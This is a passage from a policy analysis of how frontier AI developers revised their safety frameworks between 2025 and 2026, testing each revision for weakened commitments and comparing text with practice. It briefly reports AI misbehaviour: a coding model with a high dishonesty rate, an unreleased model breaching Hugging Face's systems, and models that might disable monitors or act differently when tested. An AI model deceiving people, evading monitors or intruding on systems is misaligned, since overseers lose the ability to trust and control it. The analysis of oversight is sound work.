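The new threshold is clearer and uses the AI models of 2023 as a fixed baseline. But the consequence of crossing it is still weaker than under version 2.2, when Anthropic expected its highest weapons threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards.

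The other changes mostly concern who sees the Risk Reports and who checks them:

- **Trustees:** Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of any Risk Report, whether or not it covers a highly capable model. It must also approve the reviewers. This repairs much of the weakness in the original trigger, although the review may be private.
- **Employees:** Version 3.0 gave all staff with regular clearance the full report. Version 3.4 guarantees it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but it had also relied on staff to notice excessive redactions.
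- **Redactions:** Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public report and to aim to give a brief reason.
- **Internal models:** By version 3.4, an internal model no longer had to appear in a Risk Report because of weapons risks alone. Only risks from misalignment or automated research count.
- **Pausing:** In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it may consider pausing in situations that Appendix A does not cover. This is useful as a statement of intent, but "may consider" binds it to very little.

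### How the five revisions fare

These verdicts compare each version with the previous one and do not yet excuse any losses.

| Revision | Line-by-line test | Balance test | Core test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 to 3.0 | Fails | Fails on most weightings | Fails |
| 3.0 to 3.1 | Fails | Probably fails | Fails if mixed changes count as losses |
| 3.1 to 3.2 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 3.2 to 3.3 | Fails | Too close to call | Fails if mixed changes count as losses |
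| 3.3 to 3.4 | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |

Version 3.0 fails the core test on all three counts, with fewer risks covered, a threshold removed and weaker consequences. To pass the balance test, its average gain must be worth nearly twice its average loss, since Zhu's counts give 56 losses and 30 gains. A reader who wants to pass it has to accept roughly the following:

1. Anthropic would almost certainly not have paused, and the promise did little to improve its safeguards in the meantime.
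2. Risk Reports will be candid, and someone with the power to act will respond to them.
3. Better reporting on some dangers can make up for dropping cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first two assumptions are defensible but uncertain. The third is a choice about the test. A reader who doesn't let gains on one danger offset losses on another must conclude that the revision fails, whatever they think of the pause.

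Zhu traced version 3.1 in full and found four weakened commitments, one addition and nothing strengthened. Anthropic had described its changes as mostly clarifications.

Version 3.2 is the first revision by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to pass all three tests, judging by its changelog, which lists only new powers and briefings for the trustees. It passes only when compared with version 3.1. All five revisions fail when compared with the strongest earlier form of each commitment, because none of them restores the promise to pause.

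## Whether a stated reason can excuse a weakening

So far, every loss has counted in full, however well the developer explained it. But some of these changes may have been made for good reasons, and a test that ignored those reasons would reward developers for keeping commitments they know to be mistaken. The revisions by xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver are useful cases because they range from having no explanation to having a frank list of changes.

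### What an excuse needs

A reason should meet four conditions before it can excuse a weakening:

1. The developer identifies the change, so that someone who reads only its account learns which commitment became weaker.
2. The developer gives a reason.
3. The reason bears on that particular change.
4. The developer considered less damaging alternatives and explains why it rejected them.

A company needs to identify a weakening as well as give a reason for it, because outsiders can't assess the reason for a change they don't know about. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that without a changelog, outsiders can't tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it.

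A stated reason often applies to only part of a change. For example, OpenAI's criticism of its old method of assessing safeguards justified a new method but didn't explain why the company also gave up its fixed limit on the remaining risk.

Considering alternatives matters because a reason for changing a commitment often justifies only a small change. A developer can replace a poor test used for a threshold with a better one, or add a grace period to a deadline that is too tight.

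A reason that meets all four conditions may still be false or too weak, so the reader has to judge that as well. The table applies the conditions to six changes.

| Weakening | Identified? | Reason given? | Does it bear on the change? | Alternatives discussed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI drops external testing of safeguards, August 2025 | No | No | | |
| xAI drops its numerical criteria, June 2026 | No | No | | |
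| Meta narrows its framework's scope, March 2025 | No | No | | |
| Meta changes "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", April 2026 | Yes | No | | |
| Microsoft doubles the interval between reviews, February 2026 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Anthropic gives up its promise to pause, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least one |

### No explanation: xAI

xAI has revised its framework four times and has never published an account of what changed, so readers have to compare the files themselves.

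In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), released in February, xAI promised to have both internal and "qualified external red teams" test the safeguards of Grok, its main model. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The final version, *Risk Management Framework* (2025), released in August, omits that promise. In it, xAI commits to keep evaluating how well its safeguards resist attack, but doesn't say who will do the evaluating. The final version still mentions external red teams as possible recipients of unredacted documents, so someone who searched for the phrase could easily miss that the testing promise is gone.

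xAI had not stopped using outside testers altogether. In the same document, it cites independent assessments of how well its models carry out cyberattacks. But those were past tests of the models' abilities, whereas the draft had promised future tests of the safeguards.

The August revision also weakened the emergency plan. In the draft, xAI said that if it learned of an imminent threat, it "would" immediately notify law enforcement and "would" temporarily shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely. In the final version, it "may" do these things. Even the draft was not quite a firm promise, since xAI introduced the list as steps it would "potentially" take. xAI also deleted a sentence under which safeguards counted as adequate only if a model's test scores stayed within the stated thresholds.

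xAI's best defence would be that the February document was only a draft. The company had marked every page as one and meant it for models not yet in development. Most of the thresholds were placeholders, written as "X%" with an example beside them, and in August xAI adopted two actual criteria for deployment. All this makes the losses less serious, but it doesn't excuse them. The document's draft status explains why something might change, and applies equally to every sentence in it, so it can't explain why xAI dropped the outside testers in particular.

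In December 2025, xAI made a smaller revision, mostly for the better. Zhu counted one weakening, three strengthenings and five additions. For instance, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) adopts California law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The previous version focused on events with more than 100 deaths. xAI didn't announce these improvements either, which is some evidence that its silence about the losses was a habit and not an attempt to hide bad news.

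The largest loss came in June 2026, when xAI dropped its two numerical criteria for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. Under its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI instead judges from the evidence as a whole whether each risk is "acceptable", with a safety margin. The framework refers to risk tiers but doesn't define them.

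There were good reasons to replace the honesty criterion. In MASK, a model is asked the same question neutrally and under pressure, and conflicting answers count as a lie. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August version, describes a test where a model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The critique argues that this has little to do with whether a model secretly pursues its own goals, and that a model with such goals might behave honestly in order to be deployed. The 50% limit was also loose. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model could have passed without giving one honest answer, by lying 49% of the time and evading the rest of the questions.

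The new approach has some advantages. xAI now says it will proceed with development, as well as deployment, if it finds the risks acceptable. It has also added manipulation to the dangers it assesses. A model that did well on MASK but tried to escape from a test environment would have met the old numerical criterion for loss of control, but could fail the new assessment.

These arguments don't excuse the change, because they come from a critic and not from xAI. Readers may consider the old criterion's flaws when judging how much its loss matters. But if they could also supply the excuse, a developer would do best to give no reason and let its supporters find one. The case against MASK also doesn't apply to the limit on restricted questions, which AI Lab Watch considered inadequate but "on the right track". And a poor test is a reason to find a better one rather than to drop numerical criteria.

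xAI had once promised to be more open about such changes. In the February draft, it said it would make any material changes to its benchmarks or thresholds public within a reasonable period. The August version doesn't include that promise, so the company was free of it ten months before it removed the numbers.

### Candour without reasons: Meta

In its changelog for April 2026, Meta is unusually direct about what changed and in which direction. The measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the measure for critical-risk models went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

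The changes are smaller than these labels suggest. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) paired "Do not release" with an instruction to reduce the risk to moderate, the level at which Meta could release a model. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpreted this as a plan to mitigate a dangerous ability and then release the model. Under the new version, Meta won't deploy a high-risk model externally without strong additional evidence that its safeguards withstand attack. Zhu codes the change as mixed.

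The change to the rule for critical-risk models is also mixed. Under the old rule, Meta would pause development while it investigated such a model, and could resume once it had "identified" adequate mitigations. Now it may continue only after it has implemented and validated them, which is stricter. However, the summary table in the same document requires only that risks be "within acceptable levels".

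The changelog is less clear about a loss in security. Version 1.1 limited access to a high-risk model to "a core research team". The new version calls for "heightened access controls", which could mean the same small team or a much larger group with stronger login security. In the changelog, Meta says only that it will initiate security processes "commensurate with the threshold".

It also gives no reasons for the weaker commitments, even though in the same document Meta promises that when it updates the framework, it will publish a justification "as recorded in the change log". That promise could be read as covering only later updates. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta's public announcement, calls the revision "more rigorous" and says that advanced models need a safety approach that scales with them. That might explain the new tests, but not the looser access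 rule. The announcement doesn't mention the new labels.

Being open about a weakening should not be enough to pass the test, because a developer could then delete all its thresholds and pass by listing the deletions accurately. Openness is still valuable because it lets outsiders judge the changes for themselves, and Meta deserves credit for it.

The 57 commitments Meta added are a better defence. They include a new risk domain, loss of control, under which Meta checks whether its models disable their monitors or behave differently when they detect a test. Meta also promises to publish a preparedness report with each major release, to explain its redactions where it safely can, and to test whether its models follow a published description of their intended behaviour.

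These gains belong in the balance test. With Zhu's 13 strengthenings, they make 70 gains against 11 losses, so the revision passes unless the average loss matters more than six times as much as the average gain. That total probably overstates Meta's improvement somewhat, because a detailed passage about the contents of a report counts as many separate commitments. But the additions don't excuse the weaker access rule, because an equivalent replacement has to protect against the same thing, and a report on a model's abilities won't stop someone from copying its weights.

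### An old text that was not the original

Meta had already changed its framework once between these versions. In March 2025, it cut "match or exceed" to "exceed" in the framework's scope but kept the version number. Zhu found a second material change in the replacement file. The rule against releasing high-risk models now referred to models that help with a "threat scenario" instead of a "catastrophic outcome". This arguably strengthened the rule, since a threat scenario is only part of the path to a catastrophe.

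Meta identified neither change, so it gave no reason that could excuse the narrower scope. The 2026 changelog made the omission worse by quoting the "exceed" wording as the old definition. It lists a first version in February 2025 and the new one in April 2026, with no version in between.

The new definition restores most of what was lost. It covers any model likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models, and any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A new flagship that only matched a rival's best model would normally qualify. The definition is considerably broader than the wording the changelog quotes, but much of the added coverage was already in the original, so an accurate list of changes can still mislead if the developer compares the new text with the wrong earlier version.

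### Reasons that only partly fit: Microsoft and Naver

Microsoft said it was "adjusting the update cadence" from six months to twelve to "align with regulatory obligations". California and the European Union both expect developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so a developer that does so every six months already complies. Microsoft's reason shows that a twelve-month interval is lawful, but not why it had to give up the six-month one. To explain the change adequately, Microsoft would have had to say what was wrong with the old interval, for example that too little changed in six months to justify a review.

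Naver had aimed to evaluate its AI systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. In version 2.0, it replaced this schedule with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards. Its press release describes a move from "a single performance-based criterion" to separate criteria for context, use case and impact. These criteria are a sensible way to decide which systems need closer attention, since a weak model in a hospital may do more harm than a strong one in a game. But they explain why Naver dropped the sixfold trigger much better than why it dropped quarterly testing, because context and impact can also change after launch.

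### How these revisions fare

All seven revisions fail the line-by-line test against the previous version, but their results on the balance test vary. In this table, losses are commitments that Zhu coded as weakened, removed or relocated, and gains are those coded as strengthened or added.

| Revision | Losses | Gains | Balance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, second draft, February 2025 | 1 | 0 | Fails |
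| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 17 | Too close to call |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 8 | Passes |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 20 | Too close to call |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 70 | Passes |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 12 | Probably passes |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 13 | Too close to call |

Naver's gains are probably overstated, because Zhu had to use a summary page as the 2024 version and may have counted some older commitments as new.

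xAI's August 2025 revision fails the core test because of its weaker emergency plan, and the June 2026 revision fails because it removed both numerical criteria. Meta's fails more narrowly, on the access rule for high-risk models. The changes to Microsoft's and Naver's schedules don't count in the core test, which leaves out how often a company reviews its framework or tests its models.

The explanations don't reverse any of these failures. xAI gave none, and Meta's didn't cover the change that matters most for the core test.

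### What the law requires of a revision

Two sets of rules now require developers to explain revisions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models using more than 10^26 operations must publish a framework, comply with it, and review and update it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

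Zhu reports that companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must attach a changelog to each update, stating how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, within five business days.

California requires a developer to publish its revised framework with a justification, and the EU Code requires it to state how and why the framework changed. Neither rule stops the developer from weakening the framework. A company could delete its threshold for cyberattacks, publish the new text with the explanation that its tests were too immature to support one, and comply with both. American water law, by contrast, generally forbids a renewed permit from being less strict than the old one unless it qualifies for one of the law's exceptions.

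California's lawmakers chose this approach. In an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, the State Assembly called it a "light-touch approach" and noted that it did not "prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. Companies only had to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

The law does more to ensure that a company's stated reasons are true than that they are good. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The bill provides for civil penalties. A company might therefore break the law if it claimed to have dropped a test because it was unreliable when its model had in fact failed, though it would not break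 the law by giving a weak but true reason.

xAI's June 2026 revision shows how uncertain the duty is. The company had said in December that its framework complied with SB 53. Replacing both numerical criteria looks like a material modification on any ordinary reading, and Zhu, whose coding rules date from September, found no account of the change. This doesn't establish a violation, because the law doesn't define "material modification". Zhu notes that the term applies to the framework as a whole, so a court might decide that a document with some weaker and some stronger commitments had not changed materially overall.

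### Listing every change

Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong document, because a general explanation of why a framework changed can leave out what changed, which readers need to know first. He proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and state whether the commitment became stronger or weaker, in a form readers can check against the text.

For Google DeepMind's lower AI research threshold, such an entry might read: "Removed the example figure of 2x and the 2020–2024 baseline. Weaker." In its announcement, the company said instead that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

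Zhu acknowledges that a company could comply in form only, by publishing a redline that marks every altered comma and leaves readers to find the few edits that matter. He nevertheless says that a redline would satisfy the duty "mechanically". That doesn't fit the proposal, because a redline doesn't show whether a change strengthens or weakens the framework. When he traced Anthropic's version 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, but nothing Anthropic published gave the direction of two of them. The duty would work better if it required both a redline and a list of the material changes that gives the direction of each.

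Developers would also be grading their own changes, and a company would be tempted to label most of the mixed ones "stronger" or "clarified". A third label for mixed changes would help. Requiring the company to quote the old and new wording side by side would also help, because readers could then dispute a label without searching two long documents.

Deciding which changes are material might also be too hard, though Zhu's own checks are encouraging. He gave two AI models his coding rules and a sample of fifty items, and they agreed with him almost completely on which changes were material and closely on what had happened to each commitment. They agreed much less about whether the company had properly announced a change, but a developer making a list would not have to decide that. The main weakness is that no other person coded the changes independently, so the checks show that different readers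 can apply Zhu's rules consistently, but not that the rules are right.

The work seems manageable. Anthropic's version 3.0 would have needed 86 entries, which is long for a public notice, but writing them would take little effort compared with rewriting the policy. Zhu used an AI system for the first pass through all his material, and a company could do the same. Readers may miss important changes among the trivial ones in a long list, so developers should put changes to risks, thresholds and consequences first.

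Even a perfect list of changes would meet only the requirement that the developer identify them. Meta's changelog came fairly close to what Zhu proposes, but Meta still weakened its access rule without giving a reason.

### How generous to be

Developers can make a strong case for broad excuses. They wrote the early commitments before anyone had much experience with dangerous capabilities, and some were guesses. Anthropic called its first autonomy tasks placeholders, and xAI wrote "X%" in place of thresholds. A developer that has to defend every correction at length may keep a bad test rather than replace it. Staff who spend weeks documenting rejected alternatives also have less time to build safeguards.

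But "we were guessing" could justify any change to any early commitment. If the commitments were guesses, some should have been too lax and others too strict, and developers should have strengthened some and weakened others. In Zhu's count, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated them. Without the mixed changes, which Zhu counts as weakenings, the share is still 70%.

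This is weaker evidence of a one-sided process than it looks. Developers may have started out strict on purpose, in which case honest corrections would mostly loosen the rules. They may also correct a lax framework by adding new commitments instead of strengthening old ones. Zhu found 173 additions, and counting them as gains gives 249 gains and 230 losses. The figures don't show whether developers are correcting mistakes or reducing their own burdens, so each stated reason has to be assessed separately.

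A more basic problem with broad excuses is that a company can always find one. It can say that the science is immature, that it needs flexibility, or that regulators expect something different. Many companies also warn in their frameworks that changes are likely, as Microsoft does when it says it expects to revise its document "significantly over time", but a general warning doesn't explain any particular change.

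A general explanation is weak evidence that a developer had good grounds for a change, because developers without good grounds can easily write one too. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer had good grounds. Suppose also that developers with good grounds publish a general explanation 95% of the time, and those without do so 80% of the time. Seeing one then raises the chance of good grounds to only about 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). Now suppose the explanation describes what the developer learned, which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. If 70% of developers with good grounds can supply that, and only 10% of the others can, the chance rises from 50% to about 88% (0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.10)).

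The figures are invented, but they show why an excuse should depend on details that are hard to supply without good grounds. Developers could still correct their early guesses, provided they said what they had learned since. The justification required could also depend on how much the change weakens the framework. A sentence is enough for a longer review interval, while removing a threshold requires evidence and a serious discussion of alternatives.

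Such an explanation can be short. xAI could have written that it was dropping its honesty criterion, a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, because the test measures whether a model lies under pressure and not whether it pursues aims of its own. It could have added that a lower limit, which it had considered, would have the same flaw, and that it would keep the existing limit until it had chosen a better test, which would have left no gap in the framework to excuse.

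## When the text and the practice move apart

A non-regression test compares documents, so it misses cases where a company breaks a strong framework or takes precautions that a weak one doesn't require. These cases matter because people's safety depends on how companies behave.

### xAI's honesty limit

xAI's August 2025 framework allowed a model to be deployed only if it lied less than 50% of the time on the MASK test. Soon afterwards, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model whose model card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI said this was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general-purpose assistant.

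That could be a reason to exempt coding models, but xAI had not written that exemption into the criterion. The reason is also only partly convincing, because programmers let coding models change files and run commands, and a model that falsely reports fixing a fault can do real damage.

When xAI revised its framework in December 2025, it did not change the 50% limit. The revision therefore passes a non-regression test on that point, even though the company had already released a model well above the limit. This somewhat supports Williams and Freund's preference for dropping such commitments openly.

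The breach may not have made anyone less safe, because MASK is weak evidence of whether a model pursues aims of its own. But outsiders could see the breach only because the framework contained a number. xAI removed that number in June 2026, so the same score would no longer contradict anything specific in the text.

### Anthropic's threshold and its November precautions

Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but by the end of November it was holding models back anyway.

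On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company relied on the part of the threshold about a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, it had published a system card (an account of a model's tests) for its new Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding on Anthropic's website.

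On 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several precautions in an essay:

- Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.
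- It limited the use of one frontier model inside the company while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It began moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work.
- It will try waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

The six-week delay applies to training, while the release pause lasts until the classifiers are good enough. News reports sometimes merged the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presents the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. Neither measure affects models that customers already use, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

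### What the policy required in November

Once Anthropic had met the threshold, version 3.4 of its policy called for Risk Reports, an outside review if the company redacted a report heavily, and the security research, logging and alignment tests already planned for this stage, some of them only as Roadmap goals. Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models.

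It was not even clear whether Anthropic had to get an outside review. That duty depends on whether a report covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic had based its determination on models that did not yet exist. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

The two promises to delay in Appendix A probably didn't apply either. One requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so such evidence is hard to find. The other requires strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, which would be difficult to show from outside those companies.

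In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral". Version 3.4 permitted them, since Anthropic had stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

### What version 2.2 would have required

The older policy might have required a much longer delay, but the November determination alone doesn't establish this, because the thresholds differ. Under version 2.2, a model crossed the upper research threshold if Anthropic observed or projected as much growth in effective compute in one year as two years would bring at the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was an increase of roughly 1,000-fold in a year.

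In version 3.4, Anthropic gives an example of a doubling, from ninefold growth a year to 81-fold. A year of 81-fold growth equals only about 1.2 years of progress at the older rate of 35-fold a year (log 81 ÷ log 35). The example leaves out improvements made after pretraining, which version 2.2 put at a factor of three a year. Including them raises the baseline to 27-fold and the doubled rate to 729-fold, or about 1.9 years of progress at the older rate. A company could therefore cross the 2026 threshold while falling somewhat short of the 2025 one.

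Under version 2.2, the next model would have needed at least ASL-4 security if it was likely to cross the upper threshold. The detailed rules on withdrawing models, deleting weights and pausing training covered only missing ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic had not yet said what ASL-4 involved. But it had promised to describe the safeguards for any threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. It had also made a general commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate protection. Unless it used its exception for reckless competitors, Anthropic would therefore have had to wait until the security was ready, which Karnofsky thought might take years.

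The lower threshold of version 2.2, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, would probably have applied as well. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that it was becoming harder to rule out that the model had. Once Anthropic could no longer rule this out, it would have had to make a written case that the risk from the model's own goals was acceptable, and to have ASL-3 security, which was already in place.

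| Step Anthropic took | Version 3.4 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay training by at least six weeks | Probably voluntary | Required until ASL-4 security was ready, if the model was likely to cross the upper threshold |
| Pause general releases until classifiers improve | Voluntary, if the classifiers were still as robust as the original ones | Required if they were too weak against weapons misuse and no temporary measure would do |
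| Limit internal use of one model | Voluntary | Possibly required, depending on the model's abilities |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Voluntary | Not required |

The second row depends on which kind of misuse the classifiers handled too poorly, which Amodei does not specify in the passage Johnson quotes. Version 2.2 had a firm standard for weapons but no threshold for cyberattacks. If cyberattacks were the problem, Anthropic did more in November than either version required.

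### How much the voluntary steps prove

These precautions are the best available evidence that a company can drop its promise to pause and still slow down when it matters, which is the defence of version 3.0. They also disprove any prediction made in February that Anthropic would never again delay a model for safety.

It is harder to say what the delays achieved. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks this figure is slightly too low. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The estimates differ so much partly because Amodei is describing a commercial sacrifice, while Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's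 smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei expects it to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time.

Lifland thinks the 14-day waiting period matters more. He estimates that if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei recommends that legislators start with 60 to 90 days.

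A short delay can still reduce risk if the company uses it well. Six weeks of better security could prevent a theft even if the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only three days, and Lifland's figures don't measure that benefit. Senior engineers who move to safety work may also stay there after the delay ends. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens had already moved indefinitely in the preceding months.

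But a six-week delay is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept one lasting years, which the old promise might have required. The financial cost also seems to have been bearable. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have contributed to the rise, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

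### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's conduct is harder to compare with its framework, because version 2 required the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model.

In August 2026, after finding that Astra might have reached that level for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare models for deployment. Axios reported that OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. A significant number of research workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity would stay paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI was also responding to a security failure in July, when another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

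The pause was stricter than the framework in one respect, because workloads had to meet the new standard before they could continue, not just have it specified. It may also have been looser, because it covered "a significant number" of workloads rather than all of them. Whether OpenAI fully complied depends on what counts as further development and on when it finished specifying its safeguards. An outsider would need internal dates to settle either point.

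OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed this to alignment tests in which the model fell short of company standards. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Version 2 has no threshold for deception, although it requires safeguards against misbehaviour by highly capable models. OpenAI therefore seems to have relied at least partly on standards outside its framework, and nobody could have predicted the decision from the text alone.

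OpenAI's promised rewrite of the framework might close that gap, but the company was still working on it in late September, so version 2 is the latest text to judge. The right baseline for the new version will be version 2, not the company's practice in 2026. Adding OpenAI's tougher security standard to the framework will therefore be a gain, even if the company already meets it. It will be a loss if the new version permits some development of Critical models before OpenAI specifies safeguards for them, even if the wording describes exactly what the company did in August.

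### What outsiders can see

To judge practice, an outsider needs evidence of what a company did, and most of that evidence comes from the company.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who decides what goes in |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results and safeguards for one model | The developer |
| Risk report | Abilities, safeguards and remaining risk across several models | The developer, which may redact parts |
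| Outside assessment | Whether unpublished evidence supports the public claims | The assessor, within the access the developer grants |
| Securities filing | Risks that matter to investors | The developer, under securities law |

In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged the limits of Anthropic's model cards and risk reports. They run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

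Anthropic's August risk report shows why that choice matters. The company wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of AI progress "by less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate for a factor of 1.2. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

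A measured factor of 1.97 is too close to 2 for either side to be confident, since an error of 2% would reverse the answer. The example shows the value of giving an assessor access to the private evidence, but also a limit. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing some of the forecasts for future models. The November determination rested on expectations about such models, so outsiders know its result but can't check much of the reasoning.

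Even the company may lack timely evidence. In a filing on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had identified a significant acceleration in its development only after it happened. Outsiders who wait for published results will usually learn of an acceleration even later.

Evaluators who work inside a company can do better. Anthropic now gives METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". With that access, they could check whether a monitoring system covers all the traffic it is supposed to, or whether a paused training run has really stopped. The arrangement is voluntary, so the company still decides how much they may see and publish, at least until a law requires such access.

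### Why the same safeguards can protect less

Conduct can also stay exactly the same while protection declines, because the models grow more capable. For misuse, the expected harm is roughly:

number of attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance that a success leads to serious harm

A more capable model raises the last factor, because each person who gets through receives better help. Suppose people try to use a model for something dangerous 10,000 times a year.

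| | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeed | Chance of serious harm per success | Expected serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 99% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| New model, same safeguards | 99% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| New model, better safeguards | 99.5% | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
| New model, safeguards that keep pace | 99.9% | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |

In the third row, the developer has halved the number of successful attempts, and comparing the texts or the safeguards would show an improvement, but people still face five times the original risk.

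The real effect could be larger or smaller. A stronger model may attract more attempts at misuse, and its weights become more valuable to thieves. If the danger comes from the model itself, greater ability may also help it get around its monitors, so the same safeguards catch less. But better models can also help defenders, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its original ones. It paused the release of new models because, Amodei said, the current classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic could apparently have released the models without breaking its promise, because the required robustness depends on the original classifiers and not on the abilities of the model being guarded.

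Fixed reporting schedules weaken in the same way when progress speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-month gap between reports covers about as much progress on such tasks as a year did before.

A developer can avoid this by promising a result, such as keeping the risk below a stated level, instead of a particular measure, such as a minimum blocking rate. A promised result demands more of the developer as models improve, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed measure, which gradually protects less. The strongest frameworks would therefore need both. Replacing a promised result with a fixed measure can weaken a framework over time, even if the measure achieves the result on the day it takes effect. A reviewer can detect this by comparing what both versions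 would require for a hypothetical future model as well as for today's models.

### What a verdict on the text can still do

Testing a framework's text for regression shows what the company has left itself free to do, but not whether the company has become more dangerous.

Anthropic's freedom to change its practice without revising its policy matters most when precaution becomes expensive. It could end its 14-day waiting period, and a comparison of policy versions would show no change. Under version 2.2, it would have had to publish a new text to drop its pause rules, and anyone could have compared that text with the old one. Amodei hopes to "formalize" the November steps over time. If Anthropic writes them into the policy, they will count as gains under a non-regression test, and removing them later will count as a loss.

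A framework's text also provides the standard for judging a company's conduct. Outsiders can say that xAI's coding model exceeded a limit only because xAI's framework set one, and Anthropic's November determination had a definite meaning only because its policy defined a doubling. A framework without such limits and definitions would be easier to comply with, but outsiders would learn less from its compliance record.

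In the November essay, Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". The sentence includes no threshold, and even outsiders who believe him would have no way of telling when it applied.
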